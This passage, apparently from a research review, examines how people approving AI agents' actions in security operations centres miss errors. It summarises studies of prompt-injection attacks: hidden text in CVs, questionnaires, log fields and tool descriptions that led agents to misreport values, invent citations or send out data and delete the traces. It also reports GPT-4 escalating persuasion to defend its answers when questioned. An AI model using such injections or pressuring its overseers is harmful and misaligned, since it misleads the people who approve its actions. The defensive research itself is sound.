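Bono's analysts showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers were studying it in aviation and other monitoring work long before language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in those settings both overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the standard names for these mistakes, errors of omission and errors of commission. At an approval gate, closing the alert for a real attack is roughly an error of omission, and isolating a healthy machine is roughly an error of commission.

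People can also rely on automation too little. In a 1997 paper summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning over-reliance, from disuse, meaning under-reliance. An approver who rejected every recommendation would never approve a false one, but would also block every useful response. A fair test therefore has to count how often people accept correct advice as well as how often they catch errors.

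Trained people doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias than the volunteers in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did realistic tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI's advice was wrong on easy items, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. But Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar task with money at stake, and false reassurance still misled many of them.

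### Nine tasks with compromised agents

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker uses a person's own agent to deceive them. They recruited 303 people through the research recruitment website Prolific. About nine in ten had a university degree, and 39 per cent worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person completed three of nine tasks with agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers had secretly compromised the agent in every task. The attacks worked in 98.9 per cent of the researchers' own test runs, so nearly everyone should have received a corrupted result.

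Some of the tasks resemble the approver's position more closely than others:

| Task | What the attack did | Resemblance to a summary of tainted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a job candidate | Hidden text in a CV raised that candidate's ranking | Close |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire produced a dangerously high score | Close |
| Assess a candidate's code | A comment in the code distorted the assessment | Close |
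| Answer a question from web sources | A web page made the agent turn off its search tool and invent citations | Partial: the agent stopped reading evidence |
| Choose a software package | A poisoned guide led the agent to recommend a malicious package | Partial: like a tampered response manual |
| Compare travel prices | A tool's description told the agent to add $10 to a competitor's fare | Partial: a false figure, but from a corrupted tool |
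| Write cover letters | Hidden text changed "University" to "Universität" | Weak: an odd spelling |
| Book an appointment and a flight | The agent copied health details into the flight booking | Weak: a leak |
| Answer emails | An email made the agent send out personal data and delete the traces | Weak: an unauthorised action |

In the first three tasks, an outsider wrote a document, the agent misjudged it, and a person relied on that judgment. The medical task is especially close to the PAYROLL example because the agent reported a wrong value from a document, and its report could have been checked against that document. Participants noticed something wrong in only 7.3 per cent of the medical attacks.

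The paper's headline figure of 8.6 per cent is the rate at which participants perceived a risk, meaning they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Those participants then described what had seemed wrong, and the other headline figure, 2.7 per cent, is the rate at which they correctly described the attack. Both figures come from the group that saw only a general disclaimer at the start. Across all three groups, which saw different warnings, the perception rate was 14.1 per cent.

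The 8.6 per cent figure matters more for an approval gate, because an analyst who finds a summary odd can open the log without knowing how the attack worked. But the figure measures what people reported noticing, and doesn't show how many chose the wrong candidate or sent the wrong medical report. Every task contained an attack, so we can't tell how many people would have reported something odd if there had been none.

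The percentages may be shares of tasks instead of people. Elsewhere, the paper lists 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, as having perceived an attack, which would make sense if noticing one attack out of three was enough to be counted. The paper also gives two different sets of sizes for its three groups. Neither problem changes the result that most attacks went unnoticed, but caution is needed with small differences between groups.

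### Why expertise didn't help

Technical experts noticed attacks slightly less often than other participants. When shown only the disclaimer, they noticed 6.8 per cent of attacks, compared with 9.6 per cent for everyone else. In the two coding tasks, none of them noticed the malicious software package, while 8.1 per cent of the others did. They noticed the distorted code assessment 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent for the others.

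Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output but assume that it worked from honest material. A SOC analyst could make the same mistake by checking whether a summary describes a plausible attack but not who wrote the records behind it. But the gaps are small, and the paper reports no significance test for them. The results are stronger evidence that technical skill didn't help than that it did harm. The experts were also mostly programmers and other IT staff, so they may have lacked a security analyst's habit of looking for deception.

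Bono's trial doesn't show a clear benefit from experience either. Analysts with less than a year in the job found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails, perhaps because junior staff sort more phishing reports in their daily work.

Knowing the particular facts may help people notice false advice more than general expertise does. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a Windows computer with a security chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three tasks and harmful advice on the last two. Eight people followed all of the harmful advice and four followed some of it. Participants were most suspicious of the advice to leave the disk unencrypted or turn off the screen lock, which contradicted what they already knew. They generally accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at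 once, because its justification (one program might catch what another missed) matched what they already believed.

The study is small, but it suggests why cover stories are dangerous. Authorised maintenance is common, so an analyst has no reason to reject a summary that mentions it unless they know that none was scheduled that night.

### Six ways people stop checking

From participants' behaviour and comments, Li and colleagues identify six patterns that led people to miss the attacks:

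- Task-focused tunnelling: people concentrate on finishing the job and stop looking for signs of trouble.
- Partial verification: they check the first few results and trust the rest.
- Utility override: the agent saves so much work that they set their concerns aside.
- Transparency preference: they take security warnings as a sign of a well-built system and trust it more.
- Algorithmic adherence: they assume that an agent that performs well is also safe.
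- Vigilance degradation: they check less after a run of good results.

Partial verification would fail on the PAYROLL summary because most of it was accurate. Vigilance degradation is a particular risk in a SOC, because users have good reason to relax once an agent has been right about hundreds of routine alerts, and they may then miss a serious one. Li and colleagues think the patterns reinforce each other until people stop using their own judgment. That is plausible, but each participant spent only 20 to 25 minutes on the tasks, which is too short to show such a decline.

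Participants rated the medical attack as the most serious but still rarely noticed it, which the paper calls an "Awareness-Action Gap". The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the severity question in the published example of the questionnaire first reveals that someone manipulated the output. Participants may therefore have judged the attack serious only after learning of it.

### Which warnings worked

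Li and colleagues compared three warnings. Only 24 per cent of the people shown a disclaimer once, at the start, noticed it. A reminder beside every response raised the share of attacks that people noticed from 8.6 to 20.0 per cent. The most effective warning, an alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced suspicious output and required the person to acknowledge it, raised that share to 25.0 per cent.

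The alert helped most when people could check the output easily. For cover letters, perception rose from 6.3 per cent with the disclaimer to 40 per cent with the alert, and for web searches from 9.8 to 50 per cent. For travel prices it rose from 7.9 to only 15 per cent, and for emails from 9.3 to 15. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. An alert on an approval screen is therefore likely to help more if the approver can easily open the relevant record. Experiments that vary what the screen shows can test this.

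In a SOC, the alert would also need software that can recognise suspicious output. The commercial filters Shah tested missed almost all of the text planted in cloud logs, so an alert that depended on them would rarely appear when needed. An unreliable alert could do harm, because people who missed an attack despite the reminders or alerts often reported trusting the agent more afterwards, and some said the warnings had made them feel safer.

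### What SOC staff worry about

People who work in SOCs already worry about this problem. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The practitioners, all of whom had used language models, included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by simulating attacks. Each sketched an ideal workflow using a language model, argued against it, and then rated five risks chosen by the researchers. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview.

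These practitioners worried more about a model dismissing a real attack and an analyst believing it than about false alarms, which have long been the main complaint in SOCs. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The practitioners reasoned that an analyst can review and discard a false alarm, but a missed attack lets the intruder carry on. Many therefore wanted models to lean towards raising false alarms, though that would send more cases to people who already have too many.

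They blamed over-reliance mostly on people and working conditions. Less experienced analysts may trust the model more, and anyone may come to accept its answers after using it for a while. Time pressure and exhaustion make a ready-made answer attractive, and sharing a decision with a machine can leave an analyst feeling less responsible for it. One SOC manager said reviews might disappear without anyone deciding to drop them, as people find that the tool works, skip one check because that is easier, and then skip more.

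The practitioners proposed several checks:

- A person should verify the output before it takes effect, and some wanted two people to agree.
- A second model should look for mistakes in the first one's answer.
- The model should give its reasons, its sources and a measure of its confidence.
- Organisations should train staff to recognise over-reliance and set rules for using the models.

Some of these checks are weaker than they appear. Two people who read the same false summary can both approve it for the same reason. One engineer warned that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer, and an analyst said its citations are not always reliable. The engineer's concern has some experimental support. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether the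 recommendations were right or wrong. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) likewise found that security analysts and students read written explanations quickly and that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

The interviews show what practitioners fear and recommend, but they don't measure how often analysts miss errors. Thurner and colleagues note that participants may have overstated how carefully they check a model's output, and a few admitted that they didn't always check it. The researchers themselves put over-reliance on the list of risks, which may have made it seem more important. Bono's measurements still support this concern, since false reassurance misled analysts much more than false accusations did. Thurner and colleagues call for an experiment in which senior and junior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and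 without a model, while the reasons, sources and confidence levels it gives are varied.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for a university SOC, which experienced analysts used on real alerts for four months. The analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90 per cent of cases. They may have relied on it too much, or they may have checked good work and kept it. The researchers attribute the high rate to having designed the agent's reports to be easy to verify. They planted no errors, so the reuse rate can't show how many false reports the analysts would have caught.

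### Asking the model whether it is sure

An approver who doubts a summary can question the model, but in one study the model responded by trying harder to persuade. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. Researchers examined 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check its answers. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and analysis to support it. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered and offered reassurance but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the large volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead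 them to override their own expert judgment.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the consultants were doing business analysis. Walsh also doesn't say how many of them accepted a wrong answer as a result. The study is better evidence of how one model responded to challenges than of how often people gave in.

Models can also fail in the opposite direction. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini abandoned correct answers when a user argued for false ones, and it kept the changed answers when asked the original questions again without the argument. So an approver can't safely treat a firm reply as evidence that the summary is right, or a retraction as evidence that it is wrong, because either may be a response to the pressure of the question.

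If an approver asks whether the failed logon really came from PAYROLL, the model answers from a context that contains the attacker's planted text and its own earlier summary. Even if the question itself doesn't sway the model, it has no better evidence than before unless it fetches something new. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested became less accurate when they reviewed their own work.

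The value of a second answer depends on how likely it is to repeat the first mistake:

P(both answers wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong).

Suppose the model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the approver asks it each question twice. If the second answer were independent and equally accurate, both answers would be wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases. If the same misleading record caused the model to repeat its mistake nine times out of ten, both would be wrong in 4.5 per cent of cases, and asking twice would expose only a tenth of the errors.

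The same limit applies to a second model that checks the first. The consultant study recommends separate "judge agents" to criticise an AI's output, and some of Thurner's practitioners proposed something similar. This can help because a different model may resist planted text that fooled the first one. But a judge that reads only the first model's summary cannot discover that the workstation was LEET, and one that reads the same tainted record may accept the same cover story.

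An independent check needs evidence that neither the summary nor the planted text could have altered. For example, *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) reports that analysts in police work frequently compared an AI's suggestions with the results of traditional behavioural analysis. In a SOC, the approver could open the original logon event, look for the same connection in another system's records, or call the team that supposedly authorised the work. Asking the model questions can still save time if it leads to such a check. "Which event contains the workstation name?" is more useful than "Are you sure?" if the approver then opens the event.

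## Is it enough to show the exact action that will run?

No. A screen can show exactly what will run and still leave the approver with a false reason for running it.

Showing the exact action solves a different problem. An agent's request for approval can misdescribe the action, as Weng explains in *What You Approve Is What Executes* (2026). The remedy is a faithful action display, a screen that shows the exact action and is generated directly from it rather than from the model's description. Engineers have worked on such displays for decades, and recent prototypes for agents perform well in tests. But most of that work assumes that the approver already knows what ought to happen, whereas in a SOC the approver usually learns that from the model's summary.

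### What you see is what you sign

Designers of digital signatures faced this problem in the 1990s. A digital signature is a value that a computer calculates from a document and a secret key. It shows that somebody used the key on that exact document, but not that the person saw the document. If the software displays one contract and signs another, the signature is still mathematically valid. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named the missing requirement "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. Josang and Alfayyadh's *Robust WYSIWYS* points out that a signature's security depends on the computer that produces it as well as on the cryptography, and that a computer someone has tampered with can make people liable for things they never agreed to.

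The slogan "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is slightly overstated. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that people never see what they sign, because they sign bits and see only one possible representation of them. The signer has to trust the software that turns the bits into words.

A hardware wallet puts that software on a small separate device, which has its own screen and stores the keys to somebody's cryptocurrency. A computer prepares the transaction, and the owner checks and confirms it on the device, so an attacker who controls the computer can't change what the owner sees there. The protection fails if the owner can't understand what the device shows. Trezor (2026), which makes these wallets, describes how a computer might show a readable description of a currency swap while the wallet showed only a string of characters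 derived from the transaction. In what the industry calls blind signing, owners approved the string and in effect trusted the computer.

According to Communications of the ACM, the signers in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit saw a legitimate transaction on the screen and approved it without checking the full details on the hardware device. *Clear Signing*, an Ethereum Foundation announcement (Bruikman, 2026), cites the theft as a reason for a new standard. Under the standard, developers write readable descriptions of what their transactions do, independent reviewers check them, and wallet providers decide whose reviews to trust. Trezor's wallets now use these descriptions to show the action, amounts and addresses in plain words. When no description exists, the wallet warns the owner that they are signing blind.

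European payment rules add a safeguard. When somebody pays online, the approval code must be tied to the amount and payee they saw, and it stops working if either changes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) takes this rule as a model for agents.

### The four conditions of consent integrity

Weng applies these ideas to coding agents, which run commands on a person's computer, and names the goal "consent integrity". The design places a mediator, a separate program outside the agent's control, between the agent and the computer. The mediator intercepts each action, lets harmless ones run, and asks the person about any that look dangerous or that it can't interpret. A system has consent integrity if it meets four conditions:

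1. Truthful rendering: the mediator works out what to display from the action itself and ignores the agent's account of it.
2. Faithfulness: the display brings out the facts that matter for security, such as data leaving the machine, a program reading passwords or a deletion that nobody can undo, even if the command disguises them.
3. Trusted path: the display and the person's answer travel over a channel in which the agent can't draw, cover anything up or answer for the person.
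4. Binding to execution: the approval covers only the action on display, and the software refuses to run any other action under it.

A system that meets only three of these four conditions can still fail. Showing the command accurately doesn't help much if the agent can press the Approve button itself, or if the command changes after the person approves it.

Binding is the easiest condition to meet. Weng's mediator calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact action, when the person approves it. It calculates the hash again before running anything and stops if the two differ. But many tools for building agents lack this check. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight of these tools' approval mechanisms. Three bound the approval fully, one did so partially, and four let the action change after approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that goes further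 and compares the changes an action made with the ones the approval allowed. In tests on 12 business tasks with deliberately introduced faults, it rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

Faithfulness is much harder, and no system can achieve it completely. A wallet transaction has a fixed format, but a command can start a script that starts another program, whose code may be unreadable. A mediator may find nothing dangerous in a command because the command is harmless or because the mediator couldn't interpret it. If the screen looked the same in both cases, an attacker could hide a dangerous command by writing it in a form the mediator couldn't interpret. Weng therefore requires the mediator to mark any action it can't classify as "uninspectable" or high-risk. The approver then at least knows that the display is incomplete, as a wallet owner does after a blind-signing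 warning.

### What the "uninspectable" label costs

Weng tested a prototype on two public collections of commands compiled by others. One lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, such as reading protected files or gaining extra privileges, and yielded 1,330 commands. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use. Programs on the prototype's trust list may run without a prompt if the prototype finds nothing dangerous in the command. The percentages below are calculated from the counts and rates Weng reports.

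| Prototype's response | Abuse commands | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt marked "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The 10.0 per cent of abuse commands that passed silently all used programs on the trust list. A shorter list would catch more of them but would interrupt people even more often during normal work. The prototype already marked 87.0 per cent of ordinary commands uninspectable, mostly because their programs weren't on the list. Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines commands as they arrive can't avoid this trade-off between catching abuse and interrupting people.

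In the table, the label "uninspectable" also appeared more often on ordinary commands than on abusive ones, so it gives an approver no particular reason to suspect an attack and is less informative than a prompt that names a danger. The comparison is rough because the two collections cover different programs, but people will probably learn to click through a warning that appears on seven out of eight ordinary commands.

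*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes another way to handle commands that a mediator can't decode. The system runs the command, records its effects and keeps the result only if the approver accepts it. The approver, in this case a language model, receives the raw command and a report of what it did, so it doesn't have to predict the command's behaviour from its text. The instructions warn the approver that a command may be unsafe even if the report shows no network or credential effects, since it can also arrange for something to happen later. A SOC could test a script this way on a spare machine, but isolating a payroll server, even provisionally, would interrupt payroll.

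Weng built only the part of the design that decodes actions, writes the display and binds approvals to actions. Weng assumed the trusted path and assumed that the agent can act only through the mediator. If either assumption fails, an accurate display does not protect anyone. The tests used lists of commands and a program imitating a compromised agent, with no commercial agents or human approvers. Weng also leaves open whether people would understand an accurate display.

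The decoding problem is smaller for many SOC actions than these figures suggest. A request to isolate a computer through a security product has a few fixed fields, so software can display it exactly. Weng's trade-off matters more for agents that run their own commands on the machines they investigate.

### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a more complete system for agents that use a web browser. Such an agent might fill in a form for its user without noticing that a hidden field sends the contents to somebody else. An ordinary confirmation describes the action using the page's own button label or the model's text, and an attacker can influence both. Irshad and colleagues want the description σ to come from sources the attacker can't alter:

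σ = g(θ(a), I)

Here θ(a) stands for the true details of action a, such as the recipient and amount, and I is the instruction the user typed. The function g turns them into the description on the card. The system has five components:

- Provenance fencing labels each piece of text the model reads as coming from the user or from the web page.
- The action descriptor reads the destination, recipient, amount and any file from the form that the browser is about to submit.
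- The card shows those details in the browser's own interface, where the page can't draw, and makes Deny the default.
- The risk gate marks an action as elevated risk if it involves an outside recipient or an amount that the user never mentioned, or if the user asked only to read something and the agent tries to submit something.
- Execution binding compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops the action if they differ.

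The researchers tested the system on 24 scenarios, 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Without any approval step, attacks succeeded in 68 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the model. With the card, no attack succeeded on any model. The 100 per cent figure comes from a model with only seven usable trials, but two other models went through every scenario three times, and attacks on them succeeded in 68 and 83 per cent of trials without the card. The next table combines 293 trials on five models.

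| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary confirmation | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| Card without provenance fencing | 0% | 77% |

The ordinary confirmation barely helped, while the card stopped every attack and hardly reduced the number of completed tasks. The last row suggests that labelling the text contributed little and that the protection came from reading the real action and checking it.

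The approver was a short program, not a person, and it followed a different rule for each kind of screen. With an ordinary confirmation, it refused only if the description contained a word such as "delete" or "transfer" that the user's task didn't. With the card, it refused every action marked as elevated risk. The 0 per cent result therefore shows that the system flagged or blocked every attack that reached it, but it also assumes that the approver always heeds the flag, which analysts in a hurry may not do.

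Kodathala and colleagues tested whether showing the exact action helps when the approver relies on the agent's explanation instead. They built a card that a separate gateway generates from the exact action, with the agent's explanation underneath in a box marked as untrusted. Using simulated approvers, they replayed 609 pairings of a user's task with an attack, in which the agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked. When the approver compared the displayed action with the task, attacks succeeded 3 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent when the screen showed only the agent's description. When the approver believed the agent's explanation, attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time with either screen. Removing the explanation from the card lowered that rate to 5 per cent.

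The researchers also gave the screens to 15 current language models acting as approvers. The models refused 30 per cent of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98 per cent when they saw the card. Removing the explanation made almost no difference for the models. The card also led them to refuse 16 per cent of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked wrong. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2 per cent. These results are good evidence that an exact display gives a careful approver enough information to spot a misdescribed action, but how often people would use it is still unknown.

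### A true action with a false reason

In the PAYROLL case, all four of Weng's conditions could hold and the decision would still be wrong. The log listed LEET as the source of the failed logon, but in LevelBlue's demonstration, planted text led the model to report PAYROLL instead. Suppose the agent then asks to isolate PAYROLL. The mediator reads the request and accurately displays "Isolate PAYROLL". The agent can't tamper with the screen, the analyst approves, and the software isolates PAYROLL and nothing else, so a healthy machine loses its network connection.

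The request contains nothing that could reveal the mistake. In Microsoft's documented interface for isolating a device, the request identifies the machine by an ID, 40 characters long in the example, and includes an isolation type and a comment. To name the machine correctly, the display would have to look up the ID in the organisation's own inventory, because a name supplied by the model might be wrong. The approver would then know which machine was about to go offline, but not whether anything had happened on it.

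The comment that Microsoft requires creates a further difficulty, because if an agent fills it in, the exact action includes text written by the model. Microsoft's example comment gives the reason for the isolation, "due to alert 1234". If the agent's comment gives a false reason, a display that reproduces the request word for word would present that reason as part of the verified action. The screen should mark the comment as the model's text, as Kodathala and colleagues do with the agent's explanation, but an approver who still believed it would be no better off than one who had read only the summary.

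The browser and payment examples avoid this problem because the approver knows the right answer in advance. Somebody who asked an agent to pay Alice $20 can see that a card showing another payee is wrong. In Irshad and colleagues' formula, that knowledge is the instruction I. An analyst's instruction is more likely to be "investigate this alert", and the analyst needs the investigation to find out which machine to isolate. The approver can compare "Isolate PAYROLL" with the summary, but the summary also names PAYROLL, so a match doesn't show that it is the right machine.

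The card's risk gate would have trouble here for the same reason. If it flagged every machine the analyst hadn't named, it would flag nearly every containment action, and an approver who refused every flagged action would almost never contain an attack. If it accepted any machine named in the evidence, it would accept PAYROLL, because the attacker typed that name into the log.

Whether to isolate PAYROLL depends on the source records, which the formula doesn't include. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that the card doesn't prevent an agent from being misled when it only reads, such as when it incorrectly summarizes a poisoned page. Kodathala and colleagues exclude cases where a person approves a harmful action that the screen displays truthfully. These limits are reasonable for systems designed to protect actions, but in a SOC a mistaken reading is often the reason for the action.

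Showing the exact action can still help an approver who has information the model doesn't have, such as that PAYROLL has been switched off for repairs all week. It won't help when the action targets one of thousands of laptops and the approver doesn't recognize it.

### Closing an alert

The limit of showing the exact action is clearer when the action is closing an alert, because that looks harmless. According to Microsoft, software closes an alert by sending a small update that can set the status to "Resolved" and the classification to "FalsePositive", with an optional comment. The update contains no recipient, payment or command.

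The request to close a false alarm can be identical to the request to close a real attack, apart from the alert's ID. An exact display would show the approver the same thing in both cases:

| | False alarm | Real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Resolved | Resolved |
| Classification | FalsePositive | FalsePositive |
| Effect of approving | The analyst moves on | The analyst moves on and the intruder stays |

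An approver who sees the exact action can at least check whether its fields contradict each other. Microsoft's sample request, for example, classifies the alert as a false positive but gives the determination as "Malware", which an approver who saw both fields could question. This check would probably miss a case where the agent had accepted an attacker's cover story, because all the fields could be consistent with that story.

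Rules based on the type of action are also likely to classify closing an alert as safe. Weng's list of security-relevant facts covers data leaving the machine, running code from the network, reading credentials, irreversible destruction, gaining privileges and writing files outside the permitted area. Changing an alert's status isn't on that list, and it doesn't involve an outside recipient or an amount, which the Verifiable Action Card's gate checks for. A SOC that adopted either set of rules unchanged might let an agent close alerts without approval, even though false reassurance was the error that most misled the analysts in Bono's trial.

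### Which failures an exact display stops

The table shows how these results apply to a SOC, assuming the display represents the action accurately, the software ties the approval to that action, and the approver reads the screen.

| What goes wrong | What happens at the gate | Stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent describes isolating LEET but requests isolation of PAYROLL | The screen shows PAYROLL | Yes, if the approver compares the two |
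| The agent describes adding a note but requests closure | The screen shows the status changing to "Resolved" | Yes, if the approver compares the two |
| The target changes after approval | The software finds a mismatch and refuses | Yes |
| The agent wants to run a script that the mediator can't decode | The screen shows "uninspectable" | Only if the approver refuses or investigates |
| The log names LEET, but the summary and the request name PAYROLL | The screen shows PAYROLL, as the summary led the approver to expect | No |
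| The summary presents a real attack as authorised maintenance | The screen shows an ordinary closure | No |
| The agent misreads a genuine record without any planted text | The screen shows the action that follows from the mistake | No |

In the first three rows, the action differs from what the agent described or the person approved, and a faithful display or a binding check can expose the difference. In the last three, the action matches the description, but both follow from a mistake about the evidence, which even an accurate display of the action can't expose.

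SOCs still need the approval screen to show the exact action. Without it, an analyst who had checked the logs and correctly decided to isolate LEET could approve a request that isolated something else. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives four principles for approval screens, including showing the exact action and letting the reviewer inspect the events behind each claimed consequence.

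For the remaining failures, the approver needs a faithful evidence display, a screen that shows the source records behind a recommendation without passing them through the model. The software would take the logon event directly from the log system, just as Weng's mediator takes the command directly from the agent's request. The analyst would then see, beside "Isolate PAYROLL", a record with LEET in the workstation field and a paragraph of instructions where the user name should be.

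## What should the screen show beside the recommendation?

The screen should show the stored records, fetched by software that an attacker's text can't influence, and mark where the model's summary differs from them. No published design appears to combine everything an approver needs. Researchers have tested some parts, mostly on web browsing and office work, while others have only been recommended. In the table, "inference" marks an idea that follows from the failures described so far but that nobody appears to have tested.

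| Element | What produces it | Error it exposes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source records, fetched by identifier | The log store | The summary changes or omits a value | One SOC used a similar design, with no planted errors |
| A link from each claim to a field | Software that inserts or locates the value | A claim has no support | Tests on web, research and sports tasks |
| A comparison of claimed and recorded values | A parser and a text comparison | The summary gives the wrong machine, account or address | A test on saved agent logs, without human readers |
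| Labels saying who could have written each field | A fixed list for each log source | The model treats an attacker's claim as a fact | Recommendation |
| A before-and-after view of the action | The security product and the inventory of computers | The response does more harm than the problem | Partly tested; dependent systems and undo are inference |
| Gaps shown as gaps | The search tool | The model treats missing evidence as proof of innocence | Recommendation |
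| The model's text, marked unverified and placed last | The screen software | The reader mistakes the model's words for evidence | Marking is a recommendation; the position is inference |

### Fetching a record and showing it

An agent can use real records and still give the approver only prose. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system that divides each investigation among several agents. One manages the process, and another matches the alert to a workflow, such as "new user" or "impossible travel". Others then fetch evidence through typed tools, which are small programs that accept requests and return stored data in fixed formats. A final agent weighs the evidence and writes a report. The system escalates the alert if any workflow finds grounds for escalation.

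CORTEX did better than a single agent with the same tools. On alerts that needed action, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that were correct, was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the single agent. Its reported false-positive rate was 14.2 per cent, compared with 24.9. It was slower, taking a median of 152 seconds per alert against the single agent's 45. The results include no separate figure for missed attacks.

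In one of the published CORTEX cases, an established user removed multi-factor authentication and switched to a password. A tool fetched the user's directory record, which dated the account to 2019. The report contains the word "Found" for that record, "No" for whether the user is new, a verdict, and three short explanatory passages written by the model, but not the record itself. Wei and colleagues describe the reports as having explicit evidence links, but none of the ten published workflow formats has a field for a record's identifier. One format does include a raw row from a log search, but the model copies it into the answer and could alter it. The system logs its tool calls, so an auditor could find the evidence later. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that CORTEX can be sensitive to prompt injection, and they did not test its reports on analysts.

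The screen can fetch the event record directly from the log store, so that the approver sees more than the model's summary. The software takes the event's identifier from the alert, requests that event and displays the result. The model may read the same event, but the evidence panel never shows the model's copy.

Banstola and colleagues made a similar change in their university SOC. Their agent first reported its lookup results as text, which analysts wouldn't accept even when it was correct. The researchers then changed the software that performs the lookups so that it also opened each result in a browser and captured a screenshot. The model could produce only text, so it couldn't have made the images. Analysts had brought the agent three tickets in the first four weeks. They brought 105 in the next two months, and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90 per cent of those. The researchers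 also revised the report layout during this period and had no comparison group, so the screenshots may not explain all the growth. The figures show that analysts wanted to see the evidence, but not that they caught more errors with it.

An agent's log of its own actions is a poor substitute for the evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who ordered food through an agent that operates a web browser. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the browser showed only two.

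Raw records take longer to read than a summary, so the screen can show a few fields chosen in advance for each type of alert, with the rest one click away. But it shouldn't shorten the values. If it cut the account name in the PAYROLL record to fit a column, the approver would see "Administrator" and miss the planted instructions, just as they would in the summary. Pandey and Bhujang also recommend escaping raw content, which means displaying special characters as ordinary text so that planted formatting can't change the screen's layout.

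### Linking claims to evidence

The reader also needs to know which record supports which statement. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a system for checking the answers of agents that browse the web. They first examined 96 runs, in which an agent took an average of about 12 steps across five pages. Only a quarter of the steps and two-fifths of the pages were relevant to the answer.

HANSEL gives the log of an agent's run to a language model, which picks out the pages and passages the answer is based on. HANSEL then reopens those pages, restores the agent's searches, filters and scroll position, and highlights the passages. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and the agent searches in Highland Park by mistake. The reopened page shows the wrong location in its search box, where the user can correct it without starting again.

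Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four of them wrong. They used HANSEL for half the tasks and an ordinary interface showing the answer and source links for the other half. Both interfaces included the agent's step-by-step log.

| | HANSEL | Ordinary interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the participant was right | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Correct, all tasks | 82.1% | 75.0% |
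| Correct, when the agent was wrong | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |

HANSEL made checking faster and left people more confident, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, the gap was 19 correct answers against 17, out of 28 each. Some participants only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps, without examining whether those steps were correct.

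A SOC would also have to change how HANSEL selects evidence. About 80 per cent of the pages its model chose were relevant, and they included 86 per cent of all the relevant pages. The model sometimes produced passages that came from its own reasoning and weren't on the page. In a SOC, attackers could also plant text that influences the selection.

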